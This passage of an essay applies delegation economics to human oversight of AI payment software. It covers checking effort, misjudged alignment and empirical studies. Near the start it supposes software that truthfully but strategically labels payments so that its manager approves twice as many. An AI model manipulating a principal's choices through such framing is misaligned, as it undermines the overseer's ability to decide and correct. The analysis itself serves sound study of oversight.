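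This argument for lenient oversight depends on the chief executive valuing control for its own sake. If he had the same bias but valued control at less than about 1.7, he would share his information even with a fully independent board. Payment software that places no value on control would also share its information with a strict manager, so she would gain nothing by promising not to interfere.

In the same model, closer preferences also reduce monitoring when the board knows everything the chief executive knows. A fully independent, informed board has a 4.1% chance of taking control when his bias is 0.1 and a 0.34% chance when it is 0.01. The board can give him more precise advice and expects him to use it well, so it gains little by taking over.

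### Control through options and framing

Aghion and Tirole's example of helpful communication is an agent that tells the principal which few projects are relevant. This shortens her search, but it also lets the agent decide what she looks at. Suppose there are fifty feasible payment runs and the software shows the manager the three it ranks highest, each described accurately. She studies all three and picks one, but she knows nothing about the other 47, so the software has real authority over most of the decision. Her favourite is on the list if the software's ranking matches hers, but she can't tell from the list whether it does.

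Park connects this kind of control to research on framing, default options and information design. The software could truthfully describe the same run as capturing £1,000 of discounts or as making six small suppliers wait. Park also cites Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, who showed that whoever designs the signals a person receives can limit the beliefs she can form.

Suppose suppliers ask for 100 early payments, of which 40 would benefit the company. The manager approves any payment that is at least 50% likely to do so. The software's objective is to have all 100 paid, and it can identify the beneficial ones. If it showed her which ones those were, she would approve only those 40. Instead, it labels the 40 beneficial payments and 40 of the other 60 "recommended", and shows her exactly how it assigns the label. Each recommended payment then has a 50% chance of benefiting the company, so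 she approves 80, twice as many, even though the software has given her no false information.

Software that shared her priorities would have no reason to design a label like this. But it would still shorten the list of runs, because nobody can read fifty of them. A manager who trusted its ranking would have little reason to ask for the rest.

An AI's training can also limit which recommendations it will make. Park calls the range it can realistically produce its "behavioural feasible set". He assumes that prompts and context can move the probability of a recommendation only a limited distance from p₀, its value under neutral wording. He measures this distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. To reverse a recommendation, an organisation has to push its probability below one half, which requires a divergence of at least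 −½ ln[4p₀(1 − p₀)]. This is 0.51 when p₀ is 0.9 and 1.61 when it is 0.99, so a recommendation the AI is nearly certain to make is much harder to reverse.

Besides Llama before and after training, Park tested two commercial models. All four were small systems from 2024 and 2025. In one of his 20 dilemmas, a food company finds contamination that is below the legal limit but rising. It can keep producing and monitor the contamination, or halt production to find the source. In every dilemma, one option fitted the values that vendors train into their models, and the other served a legitimate business aim. Park presented each dilemma neutrally and then with pressure from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and collected 50 answers each time. He counted a reversal when a model mostly chose the vendor-aligned option under neutral wording but mostly chose the other option under pressure.

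| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured the vendor-aligned option | Reversals under pressure | Average support for that option, before and after pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama before training | 10 of 20 | 67% | 58% to 43% |
| Llama after training | 19 of 20 | 9% | 92% to 82% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25% | 100% to 74% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 2% | 100% to 98% |

Training seems to restrict Llama more when measured by reversal rates than by changes in support. Untrained Llama started near an even split, so it often reversed with a shift of 15 percentage points. The trained version shifted by 10 points, but from a much higher starting point. GPT-5 mini shifted by 26 points but reversed far less often than untrained Llama. Untrained Llama's near-even split may also reflect erratic answering as much as openness to context. Training clearly changed which option Llama recommended by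 default, but the evidence that it made Llama less responsive is weaker.

Rigidity also varied by subject. Neither commercial model reversed in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty. In dilemmas about harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed 78% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 11% of the time. A company's choice of vendor could therefore affect which trade-offs an AI recommends to the company's managers.

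In a second experiment, Park asked the two Llama versions to rank shareholders, employees, customers, communities and sustainability in eight business decisions. Training reduced the share of rankings that put shareholders first from 69% to 28%, and raised the share that put customers first from 8% to 42%. The overall weights on the five priorities were almost as unequal as before. A manager who used either version would start from a ranking that her company hadn't chosen.

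Training towards a vendor's values could raise or lower α for a particular company. In the dilemmas, both options were always visible, and no human made the final decision. Park's results therefore show how training can set the recommendations managers receive, but not how often managers follow them.

### When cheaper checking outweighs closer preferences

To compare the two effects, let checking cost kE²/2, where k was 1 in the earlier quadratic example. With B = 1, the manager sets E = (1 − αe)/k, up to a maximum of 1. If congruence rises from α₀ to α₁ while the cost parameter falls from k₀ to k₁, she becomes better informed only if

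k₁/k₀ < (1 − α₁e)/(1 − α₀e).

When e is 0.9, raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 means that the effort of checking must fall by more than 74%. For perfect alignment, it must fall by more than 82%, or by more than 98% if e is 0.99. Greater reliability therefore makes it harder for reductions in checking effort to keep up with better alignment.

The required savings also grow as alignment improves. When e is 0.9, raising α by 0.01 requires cutting the cost of checking by about 1.6% if α is 0.5 and about 6% if α is 0.95. If the manager investigates only after a reliable proposal arrives, the cost must fall by 90% as α rises from 0.5 to 0.95, and at perfect alignment she has no reason to check unless checking costs nothing.

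When an agent chooses whether to share what it knows, its real authority may not rise steadily with alignment. Suppose the software finds the answer 90% of the time and, as in Aghion and Tirole's condition, volunteers information only when α exceeds 0.9. Suppose also that this information makes checking easier, cutting k from 1 to 0.25. As α rises from 0.5 to just below 0.9, the chance that the manager is informed falls from 55% to 19%, and the share of cases the software decides rises from 41% to 73%. Just above 0.9, the software starts sharing, so the manager is informed 76% of the time and the software decides 22% of cases. When α is 0.99, those figures are 44% and 51%. Sharing therefore returns real authority to the manager at first, but further alignment shifts it back to the software unless checking keeps getting easier.

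Making checking easier can also keep a manager from giving it up entirely. When getting started lowered her payoff by 0.02, she stopped checking once α passed 0.89. If k falls to 0.25 and getting started still lowers her payoff by 0.02, she has a reason to keep checking at any α below 1.

These gains depend on which task becomes easier. A clear summary of the proposed run may save her time without reducing k. The software would reduce k by showing her the runs it rejected, with enough detail to compare them and a way to confirm that it had left none out.

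## When less checking leaves the principal worse off

A manager can know less about her payment runs without being worse off. In the quadratic example, her payoff rises from 0.60 to 0.87 when the software's congruence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. If she kept checking as much as before, her payoff would still rise to 0.78, because the runs she failed to check would suit her better. She gains the remaining 0.08 by checking less. If a rule made her check as much as before, she would lose that 0.08, and the share of unwanted runs would only fall from 3.8% to 2.0%.

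The argument does not depend on these particular numbers. A principal who knows how well aligned her agent is can always keep checking as before, so if she checks less, she must prefer the result. The agent doesn't have to be perfect either. Herrmann and colleagues point out that people let financial advisers invest for them despite fees they would rather not pay, and let doctors treat them despite wanting more of the doctor's time. A patient would have to study for years to understand every option as well as her surgeon does, and she would probably have the same operation. On this view, real authority is useful only for getting good decisions, so a principal who gets them without it saves effort.

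To answer this argument, a critic has to show either that the manager checks less than would be best for her, given how aligned the software is, or that she would have been better off with the less aligned software. Showing that she sometimes signs a bad run is not enough. Cases of too little checking are much easier to find than cases where better alignment does harm overall.

### Mistaken beliefs about alignment

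Suppose the manager believes α is 0.95 when it is 0.5. She is informed 14.5% of the time instead of 55%, so unwanted runs go through 38% of the time instead of 20%, and her payoff falls from 0.60 to 0.52. In this example, the loss is half the square of her error in checking, so small misjudgements hardly matter. Overestimating α by 0.1 lowers her payoff by only 0.004. Too much suspicion reduces her payoff as much as too much confidence does, and a manager who believes α is 0.5 when it is 0.95 also loses 0.08.

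A mistaken belief can cancel out a real improvement. If an update raises α from 0.5 to 0.6, but the vendor's advertising convinces the manager that it is now 0.95, her payoff falls slightly, from 0.601 to 0.596. With that belief, she would gain from the update only if the true α exceeded 0.61.

In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, He, Shorrer and Xia (2026) tested whether people overestimate alignment in this way. In January 2025, they asked 300 Americans to make nine decisions involving risk, patience, generosity and strategy, for real money. Participants then predicted the average choice OpenAI's GPT-4o would make when instructed to decide for a human user, and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10% of the right answer. The table gives average results for five of the nine decisions.

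| Problem | Participants' own choice | Their prediction for GPT-4o | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Smallest payment in 60 days preferred to 150 tokens in 30 days | 300 | 282 | 175 |
| Cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

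He and colleagues scored the average predictions from 0 (matching the average human choice) to 1 (matching GPT-4o's choice). The scores for the nine problems ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. In the betting problem in the table, the average prediction was further from GPT-4o's choice than the participants' own average choice was.

Participants also expected GPT-4o to share their tastes. In eight of the nine problems, someone whose own choice was 10 points above the average predicted a choice about 3.5 to 4.9 points higher for GPT-4o. Generous participants expected it to be generous even in a sharing problem they had not faced, so they weren't just repeating their earlier answers. Frequent users of AI did not predict its choices more accurately. Another 300 people, whom He and colleagues asked to predict other humans' choices, projected their own tastes about as strongly, but their average predictions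 were much closer to the truth.

GPT-4o is now an old model, and it answered without any reasoning or information about the user. For some of the other models tested, people's average predictions were closer to the AI's choices in a few problems. He and colleagues expect people to keep projecting their own tastes onto newer models, because the projection doesn't depend on what the AI chooses. However, their participants made one-off predictions without feedback, and a manager who has read a year of payment runs has better evidence about her software than those participants had about GPT-4o.

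A principal who consistently underestimates misalignment may still gain from better alignment. Suppose the manager thinks the misalignment, 1 − α, is half its true size. In the quadratic example, she checks too little at every level of α below 1, but her payoff still rises with α. He et al. show that her payoff may not rise with α when she also has a fairly safe option that requires no investigation.

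Suppose a manager can pay a supplier the usual amount, which is typically off by £10,000, or let her software decide. The software always overpays by £21,000, but she thinks it overpays by half that, £10,500, so she pays the usual amount when she has no time to study the case. Then an update cuts the overpayment to £19,000. She now believes it is £9,500 and lets the software decide. In cases where she would have paid the usual amount, her typical error rises from £10,000 to £19,000. She is worse off even though the software has improved, because she relies on it more than the improvement justifies. This could not have happened if her beliefs had been correct or if she had kept her old habits.

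### Rare and large losses

Suppose an unwanted run loses the manager 5, five times the value of the best run, instead of earning nothing, and she knows this. At an α of 0.95, signing unread is then worth 0.95 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.70 to her on average. She is informed with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.70 = 0.37, up from 0.145 when an unwanted run earned nothing. She checks more because she has more to lose, and checking beyond that would again be wasted effort. A large loss therefore leads her to check too little only if she doesn't know about it or if it falls on somebody else.

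The manager may not learn about it from experience. Suppose 99 in 100 unwanted runs cause no loss and the other causes a loss of 500, which also averages 5 per unwanted run. If she checks 14.5% of the time, about one in 2,600 of the runs she approves would be disastrous. If she approves one run a week, she could expect to wait 50 years for the first.

Until then she checks too little, but this is not usually a reason to prefer less aligned software. If she doesn't know about the average loss of 5, her payoff at an α of 0.95 is 0.67, compared with 0.70 if she knew. At an α of 0.5, her payoff without that knowledge would be −0.41, because she would sign many more unwanted runs. In this example, better alignment lowers her payoff if she is unaware of the loss only while α is below about 0.45.

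The danger is greater when a manager knows the size of the loss but underestimates its probability. Suppose she again sees only half of the misalignment. When α is two thirds, she thinks it is five sixths, which is just low enough that she won't sign anything unread, and her payoff is 0.50. When α rises to 0.75, she thinks it is 0.875 and begins to sign some runs unread. Her payoff drops to 0.37 and doesn't return to 0.50 until α reaches about 0.89.

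### Costs and benefits to other people

Even a manager with perfectly accurate beliefs may check too little when the costs fall on others. In the deadline example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.91 increased her payoff only from 90% to 91% of the best possible, while the share of runs that were both unwanted and signed rose from almost nothing to 9%. If each of these runs costs suppliers more than about 11% of the best run's value to the company, the suppliers lose more than she gains.

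Her checking may also benefit others, because when she studies a run and corrects it, the vendor can use the correction to train the software for all its customers. In the quadratic example, raising α from 0.5 to 0.95 gains her 0.26 but makes her informed about 40 fewer runs in every 100. The overall effect is negative only if others would gain more than 0.65 each time she was informed. That is a lot for one company's payment run, but a correction that improved software at thousands of companies could bring that much benefit. Less checking could also make the vendor's data misleading. A signature given after an hour's study looks the same as one given unread, so a vendor that trained its software on approvals would be treating unread signatures as evidence of what she wants.

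*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models a similar side effect across a whole society. People in the model need both general knowledge, which the community shares, and knowledge of their own circumstances. When they work to learn about their own circumstances, they also add a little to the shared knowledge. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026), an appraisal of the model, gives the example of a physician whose work on a difficult diagnosis adds slightly to medical understanding. She does all the work but receives only part of the benefit. Because the same is true of others, people make too little effort to learn even before AI arrives, and AI advice then reduces what they gain from that effort.

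In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, welfare can fall once AI advice passes a certain level of accuracy, and general knowledge can eventually disappear. This collapse happens only if people cut their effort sharply when advice improves, a condition that *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* says summaries often omit. The model varies accuracy, so it applies to alignment only by analogy, but better alignment also reduces what people gain from finding things out for themselves.

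Widely used software can also repeat one error across many principals. Suppose a small supplier has 100 customers, and each wrongly delays its weekly payment 4% of the time. If the customers make these errors independently, about four payments are late in a typical week, and the supplier almost never has to wait for 20 at once. If they all use software that makes the same error at the same time, all 100 payments are late in 4% of weeks. The supplier might go bankrupt, but each customer's manager has the same expected loss in both cases, so she has no extra reason to check. A manager who did find the error could warn the other 99, but she would have done all the checking herself.

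Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, find a related disadvantage of relying on one system. They compare a single global AI system with specialised systems that gather people's knowledge within a locality or topic. In their model, society learns less accurately about at least one aspect of the world when the global system replaces the specialised ones.

### Preferences that change

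The software may match the manager's preferences when she starts to rely on it but stop matching them later. For example, the company might lose its credit line and need cash more than early-payment discounts. If α falls from 0.95 to 0.5 without her noticing, she is in the same position as a manager who overestimated α from the start.

At her low rate of checking, she may take a long time to find out. She catches an unwanted run only when the software proposes something she would reject and she is informed, which now happens in about 6.5% of runs. On average, she would catch the first one after about 15 runs, and by then she would have signed about six others that she would have rejected if informed. If she were still informed 55% of the time, she would catch one after about four runs. Complaints from suppliers or a fall in the bank balance might alert her sooner.

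Park observes that theories of delegation generally assume an organisation can revise its own decision boundaries, for instance through monitoring and internal controls. But to do so, it has to notice that its priorities and the software's have diverged. Park and colleagues also cite research showing that people project their current tastes onto their future selves, which suggests that a manager might underestimate how soon her instructions to the software will be out of date.

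### The value of deciding for oneself

Aghion and Tirole's principal cares only about the project and the effort of checking, but real people may also value making the decision. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports an experiment designed to separate this value from the money that control brings. Whoever held the decision right chose between two projects and then paid for effort, which set the project's chance of success. Each principal stated the lowest effort she would require from the agent before letting the agent decide. If she cared only about money, she should have been indifferent at that threshold between the gamble created by her own choices and the one created by the agent's.

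Later, participants priced both gambles, which were presented as simple lotteries with no mention of who had made the choices. They valued the gamble from delegation 16.7% more on average, so they had demanded more effort from the agent than money alone justified. Bartling and colleagues found this pattern in ten versions of the game. The premium grew with the stakes and was larger when the agent's interests were closer to the principal's. People may therefore be especially reluctant to give up the right to decide when the basic model implies it is worth least. In *Choose Your Agent (2026)*, a study of AI assistance in negotiations, participants who preferred an AI adviser to an AI that negotiated for them also valued feeling in control, although advice left them with more mental work.

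People who value the right to decide may not get what they value from it if they sign off on the software's proposals without reading them. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) tested three possible motives for valuing that right in France and Japan: independence from other people, power over them, and self-reliance. Only self-reliance had a significant effect in either country. A manager who signs whatever the software proposes still has the right to decide, but she is no longer relying on herself.

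Even so, the welfare argument holds when a principal values deciding for its own sake, because she can check more. If making an informed decision herself were worth an extra 0.15 to the manager, then at an α of 0.95 she would be informed 29.5% of the time instead of 14.5%, and she would still gain from better alignment. She would be worse off if her employer set her deadlines as though only the payments mattered, or if she gave up a kind of work she valued without realising it.

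The pleasure people take in being in command doesn't always deserve protection, either. Bartling and colleagues cite Adam Smith's argument that slaveholders would never vote for abolition, partly because they loved domination. They also cite philosophers, including John Stuart Mill and Martha Nussbaum, who treat freedom of choice as part of a good life. That view supports keeping people in charge of choices about their own lives more strongly than it supports keeping a finance manager in charge of invoices.

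Sometimes the principal has a duty to someone else to consider a decision himself. Suppose an official signs an AI system's recommendation to refuse a disability benefit. The applicant may be entitled to have a responsible person consider her case and explain the refusal. If so, an official who signs without reading fails in his duty to her, even if the recommendation is correct and he would have agreed with it. The effort he saves can't alone justify this, because he has no right to waive a duty he owes her.

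### When alignment is enough to delegate

Signing without checking amounts to delegation, so the manager could ask whether she would delegate the decision openly. Herrmann and colleagues answer that question by weighing the agent's values, accuracy and reach.

Handing over every decision is even harder to justify when the agent's values may differ from the principal's. The principal should then accept the agent's choice in every possible problem only if learning its exact beliefs and values would lead her to adopt its preferences. For a limited set of decisions, she only needs to expect to do better overall by deferring.

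One example in the paper shows how accuracy and alignment trade off. Alice may open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8. Always opening it earns her 2.00 on average. Bob can rule out one of the two values that the box doesn't contain, and if he shared her preferences, letting him decide would earn her 2.33. But half the time he acts as if every prize were worth 4 more than it is to Alice, and half the time as if it were worth 3 less. Her average is therefore 1.92 when he decides. His information raises her average by 0.33 and his misalignment lowers it by 0.42, so she should decide for herself.

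The options available to an agent can matter more than its beliefs or preferences. In another example, Alice and Bob have the same beliefs and preferences, but Alice can choose only from three mediocre boxes, while Bob can also choose from two good ones. When each faces a random box from their own set, Alice earns 0.67 on average and Bob earns 1.90. She should therefore let him act for her even if he keeps up to 1.23 as a fee. If the extra boxes were bad enough and Bob were inclined to open them, his wider access would be a reason for her to refuse.

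Herrmann and colleagues turn this into a general test. For each problem that might arise, the principal estimates what she would lose through wrong decisions and gain through right ones, weighted by the problem's probability. She does this once for the problems she would face herself and once for those the agent would face, and delegates if the agent's balance is at least as good as her own. The payment software might pass when it only ranks invoices and fail once the vendor lets it create new suppliers, even though its priorities haven't changed. A manager who gradually stops checking may never make this comparison, or may not repeat it when the software gains new powers.

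She could also try delegating for a while and judge by the results. Herrmann and colleagues simulated a principal who repeatedly chose between deciding and delegating, and found that she converged on the better option. They warn that trial and error becomes less suitable as the stakes rise. It also depends on seeing how each decision turned out, which is difficult for a manager who never learns what would have happened if the rejected payment runs had gone ahead.

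Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a principal who cannot tell whether an AI is aligned and so has to limit the damage. She knows that a treatment would help 40% of patients and harm the rest. She gives the AI new information that divides the patients into groups of 40% and 60%, and asks what share of each group needs treatment. If the smaller group contains exactly the patients who need treatment, an aligned AI will report this and she will treat the right people. A misaligned AI could instead report that nobody in the smaller group needs treatment and two thirds of the larger group do. That also implies an overall rate of 40%, so it is consistent with everything she knows. She would then treat the larger group, none of whom would benefit.

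Fudenberg and Liang find that she can limit the harm by restricting how many patients the AI's report can affect. When she knows that only 25% need treatment, she can supply information that singles out 1% of patients. The AI can then change her treatment of at most that 1%, which limits both the harm from a hostile AI and the benefit from an aligned one. If a correct treatment gains as much as a wrong one loses, each additional percentage point of patients the AI can affect improves the best case and worsens the worst case by the same amount.

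## Evidence from delegation between people

Economists have paid people to play Aghion and Tirole's model as a game to test whether closer alignment reduces checking. Studies of company boards, multinational firms and governments offer looser comparisons from outside the laboratory. The agents in all these studies are human, so they may react to being checked in ways that payment software would not, but the person checking them faces much the same choice as the finance manager.

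### The authority game

*The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2013) reports the closest test, run mostly with students in Zurich. Each pair of players, a principal and an agent, had to choose one of 36 cards. One card lay face up and paid both players 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, a red one paid the principal 40 points, a blue one paid the agent 40 points, and the other 33 paid nothing. Picking a face-down card at random paid each player less on average than the face-up card.

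The principal started each round with the right to choose a card, but could give that right to the agent before either of them searched. Both players then chose a search effort from 0 to 100, which was their percentage chance of learning what every card was worth. Players gave up 6.25 points for an effort of 50 and 25 points for an effort of 100. After the search, the player without the right to choose recommended a card, and the other player chose one. Participants played ten rounds, changing partners each round.

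Fehr and colleagues set what the principal earned from the agent's blue card at either 20 or 35 points. Measured relative to the 10 points she could always have, these payoffs give an α of one third and five sixths, respectively. They also varied what the agent earned from the principal's red card, but in the model this does not affect how hard a principal in control should search. The observed efforts below come from principals who kept the decision right.

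| Principal's points from the agent's card | Agent's points from the principal's card | Predicted effort | Observed effort | Rounds in which principals delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 55 | 55.7 | 16.3% |
| 20 | 20 | 55 | 66.1 | 13.9% |
| 35 | 35 | 45 | 48.2 | 35.5% |
| 35 | 20 | 45 | 58.2 | 42.7% |

With the agent's payoff from the red card held fixed, better alignment reduced the principals' effort by 7.5 points in one comparison and 7.9 in the other, compared with the model's prediction of 10. The direction of the change supports the claim that people check less when an agent's preferences are closer to theirs, but the level of effort does not, because principals searched at least as hard as predicted in all four treatments and exceeded the prediction by more than ten points in two of them.

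Both players knew exactly what the red and blue cards would pay each of them, so the principals can't have put in this extra effort because they underestimated the agent's alignment. They could still have misjudged how hard the agent would search, but their stated expectations were mostly close to the predictions. Given those expectations, 66% of the principals' effort choices were higher than the level that would have earned them the most.

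The size of the alignment effect is less certain than its direction. Principals searched about 10 points harder when the agent earned 20 from the red card than when the agent earned 35, although the model predicts no difference. Their expectations about the agent's effort account for at most 4 of those points. Something outside the model changed effort by more than alignment did. The alignment comparison also leaves out principals who delegated, and many more delegated when alignment was high. If those who kept control were unusually keen to have it, they may have searched harder than the whole group would have, and the true effect of alignment would be larger than 8 points.

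The agents in this game also usually had nothing to recommend, because they chose an average effort of between 14 and 27 when the principal kept control. In the model, this weakens the effect of alignment on checking. If the agents had found the cards 90% of the time, the same payoffs would lead a principal to choose an effort of 42 at the lower level of alignment and 15 at the higher one. Fehr and colleagues did not test that case, which is closer to payment software that almost always has a proposal.

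The rest of the mechanism worked almost exactly as Aghion and Tirole described. Principals who knew the cards always chose their own favourite, and those who had learned nothing followed the agent's recommendation in 94.1% of cases. Real authority shifted slightly towards better-aligned agents. Average efforts imply that, as alignment improved, the share of rounds in which only the agent was informed rose from about 10% to 14% in one comparison and from 5% to 7% in the other. The model predicts a rise from 11% to 19%.

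### Why principals kept control and searched too hard

In the two treatments where the agent's card paid 35 points, the principal should have delegated every time, because an agent with the decision right searches harder. Principals delegated in only about 40% of rounds, though those who did earned 30% more in the first treatment and 45% more in the second. Judging by the principals' own expectations, delegation would have been the better choice in 68% of the cases where they kept control in the first treatment and 92% in the second, so pessimism about the agents doesn't explain why they kept it. Fehr and colleagues also ran a 50-round version with a larger reward for delegating. In the last 25 rounds, principals still delegated only 56.5% of the time.

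Principals seem to have disliked being overruled. A principal who gave up the decision right could still search and find her favourite card, but she might then see the agent choose a different one. Fehr and colleagues compared two 25-round versions of the game. In one, a principal who delegated could not search or make a recommendation, so the agent had nothing to overrule. Principals delegated 67% of the time in that version and 41% in the ordinary version, even though delegating was more profitable in the ordinary one. In a questionnaire, principals also rated the same payoff lower when they had known about a better card than when they hadn't.

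The claim about AI concerns people who keep the right to decide, so reluctance to delegate isn't evidence against it. That reluctance may even help explain why so many people want to keep a final approval they will seldom use. The extra searching is a more serious objection, since it suggests that holding the right to decide makes people want to use it well. Agents who received the right from a principal also searched too hard, choosing efforts of 59 to 68 when their expectations justified 45 to 56.

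The working-paper version of *The Lure of Authority* (Fehr, Herz and Wilkening, 2012) considers several explanations for how hard controllers search. One is generosity, because a controller who searches harder also earns more for the other player. In an extra treatment, one player did all the searching and choosing while a passive partner collected a payoff. The active players searched no harder than people who played alone, so generosity does not seem to be the reason.

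Fehr and colleagues prefer an explanation based on regret. A controller who learns nothing may regret not having searched more, so she searches harder to avoid that feeling. They measured this tendency by offering participants six small gambles. Participants who rejected more of the gambles were more likely to search too hard, though the relationship was only marginally significant. These participants were also less likely to delegate.

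Regret might also keep the finance manager checking, but she has fewer chances to feel it. An uninformed player in the game always knows that a 40-point card was available, while a manager who signs an acceptable payment run without reading it may never find out that a better one existed.

Searching too hard also had little effect on a principal's earnings in this game. A principal who exceeded her best level of effort by 15 points lost only about 0.6 of a point on average, while those who kept control typically earned about 19. Effort meant giving up points rather than doing the tedious work of reading documents. Principals kept overshooting through all ten rounds, but ten rounds with new partners are a poor guide to how a manager behaves in her second year of reading invoices from the same software.

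People without the decision right put much less effort into searching. Principals who gave up the right chose an average effort of only 16 to 21, and they chose zero in 37% to 54% of cases, depending on the treatment. Zero was nearly always a mistake, because raising effort from 0 to 5 cost only 0.06 of a point and an informed subordinate could still help an uninformed controller. These principals had chosen to delegate, so they may have been less interested in searching to begin with, but many agents who had never held the right also chose zero.

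A manager who signs payment runs still has formal authority, so she can be expected to act like the controllers who searched too hard. But if she believes that her signature changes nothing, she might act more like the subordinates who gave up. The game doesn't show which is more likely, because everyone who held the decision right knew that it would determine the outcome.

### Checking when interests match completely

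In Fehr and colleagues' experiment, the agent's favourite card was never quite as good for the principal as the principal's own favourite, so the principal always had something to gain by searching. *Monitoring your Friends, not your Foes* (Dominguez-Martinez, Sloof and von Siemens, 2010) included a case where the principal had almost nothing to gain. In that experiment, 170 students in Amsterdam played as managers and workers. The manager always made the final decision and could not delegate that right.

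First, the manager chose whether to pay 10 points to monitor the worker. The worker saw her choice and then decided whether to pay 10 points to learn what three projects were worth. If he paid and she was monitoring, she learned everything he knew. Finally, he recommended a project and she chose one. If neither knew what the projects were worth, a random choice was worth 65 points on average.

Alignment had three levels. Under full alignment, one project gave both players 100 points. Under strong alignment, the manager's favourite project gave her 100 points and the worker 80, while the worker's favourite project gave the worker 100 and the manager 80. Under weak alignment, the worker's favourite project still gave the manager 80, but the manager's favourite project gave the worker only 15.

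In the first 20 rounds, a manager who hadn't monitored could still see the true payoffs of the project that an informed worker recommended. In the last 10 rounds, she saw only which project he had picked. The table shows how often managers paid to monitor.

| Alignment | Should a manager who cares only about points monitor? | Monitored when recommended payoffs were visible | Monitored when they were hidden |
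|---|---|---|---|
| Full | No | 29% | 54% |
| Strong | Yes | 75% | 77% |
| Weak | No | 19% | 26% |

The comparison between strong and full alignment matters most for AI. In that comparison, the manager's gain from being able to impose her own choice fell from 20 points to zero. When payoffs were visible, her monitoring fell from 75% to 29%, which is the clearest experimental support for the claim that people check less as alignment becomes complete. When payoffs were hidden, her monitoring fell only from 77% to 54%, and the drop was not statistically significant.

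Many managers paid to monitor workers whose interests matched their own exactly. When payoffs were visible and interests were fully aligned, informed workers recommended the best project and managers accepted it in all 520 cases. Monitoring raised the rate at which these workers gathered information from 89% to 99%. That increase was worth about 3.5 points to the manager, but monitoring cost 10, so she lost about 6.5. Dominguez-Martinez and colleagues suggest that workers took monitoring as a sign of interest when they had nothing to fear from it.

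They attribute the extra monitoring when payoffs were hidden to a preference for control, since rational players should behave the same way in both parts. The hidden-payoff rounds always came second, so the order could have contributed, although monitoring under full alignment was not rising during the first part. If their explanation is right, a manager who can see good evidence for each recommendation will feel less need to look further. Software that attaches a contract to every payment might therefore make her less inclined to investigate, even though it makes investigating easier.

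Everyone in this game knew that 100 was the highest possible payoff, so a manager who saw that the recommended project would pay her 100 knew that no alternative could be better. But a finance manager can't tell from the contract behind a payment whether another run would have served her better.

Monitoring was also rare under weak alignment. A worker who expected the manager to impose a choice that left him with 15 points had no reason to pay for information. When payoffs were visible, 17% of monitored workers gathered it, compared with 77% of unmonitored workers. Managers kept workers motivated by not monitoring them. Software that finds the answer equally often whether or not it is monitored would not give managers this reason to avoid monitoring. The software's manager would gain the same 20 points from imposing her choice under weak alignment as under strong alignment, so she should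 monitor in both cases.

Workers' reactions also affected the case for monitoring under strong alignment. In theory, workers should have gathered information whether or not the manager was monitoring them. When payoffs were visible, they did so at a rate of 77% without monitoring and 60% with it, though the difference was not statistically significant. At those rates, a manager who monitored could expect about 76 points, roughly what she would have earned by simply accepting recommendations. Managers still chose to monitor three quarters of the time.

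Managers who did not monitor also did not simply rubber-stamp recommendations. When payoffs were visible and the worker was informed, the chosen project was the worker's favourite only 57% of the time under strong alignment, compared with 84% under weak alignment. Under strong alignment, a manager who had not monitored and received a recommendation worth 80 points could infer that one of the other two projects was worth 100 and the other 15. Some managers gambled on finding the 100-point project, though accepting 80 was the better bet.

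### How subordinates respond to authority

Herz and Zihlmann (2024), in *Perceived Legitimacy and Motivation Effects of Authority*, used the same 36-card game with 202 students in Fribourg. They varied whether the agent earned 35 or 20 points from the principal's card, and studied how agents reacted when the principal kept control. The principal always earned 35 points from the agent's card, so the experiment doesn't test whether alignment changes the principal's checking.

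Agents expected principals in control to choose an effort of about 61 under both sets of payoffs, compared with the model's prediction of 45. The agents weren't rewarded for accuracy, and their guesses don't show what the principals did. But the guesses suggest that the Fribourg agents, like those in Zurich, expected people in charge to check a lot.

When the principal kept control, the change in payoffs gave agents no financial reason to alter their effort. Yet 66% of them thought the agent should have the decision right when the principal's card paid agents only 20. Their average effort also fell from 36.9 to 34.3, though this difference was only marginally significant. Agents whose view of the principal's authority worsened most also tended to reduce their effort most. In the data from Fehr and colleagues, the same change in payoffs came with a larger fall in effort, from 26.4 to 17.3.

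Delegation between people is an imperfect guide to oversight of AI because a human agent's reliability depends partly on whether he thinks his principal deserves to be in charge. If he resents her authority, he finds fewer options for her to approve, which gives her another reason to search for them herself. Payment software with a fixed success rate would not produce this effect.

The experiment by Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof tests how much freedom managers grant, but not how much they check, because the managers had no way to investigate. In theory, a manager who delegates should leave every option open only when the chance of shared interests exceeds 70%, and should allow fewer options below that. In the experiment, managers who delegated did impose tighter restrictions when interests were less aligned.

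### Boards with ties to the chief executive

A company's shareholders are the principal, the chief executive is their agent, and the board reviews the chief executive's work on their behalf. In *External Networking and Internal Firm Governance*, Fracassi and Tate (2012) studied what happens when directors already know the chief executive, using data on 2,083 large American companies and 20,189 directors from 2000 to 2007.

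They counted a director as connected to the chief executive if the two currently served together at another company, had worked for the same company in the past, had attended the same school at the same time, or were both active in the same club or charity. About one in six outside directors in the yearly records had at least one of these ties. Many of them would have counted as independent under stock exchange rules.

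Simply comparing companies would be misleading, because powerful chief executives were more likely to get connected directors appointed, and their companies may differ in other ways. Fracassi and Tate therefore studied directors who died or retired, since these departures are less likely to reflect how the company is doing. Company value rose significantly when a connected director left this way, compared with the change when an unconnected one did.

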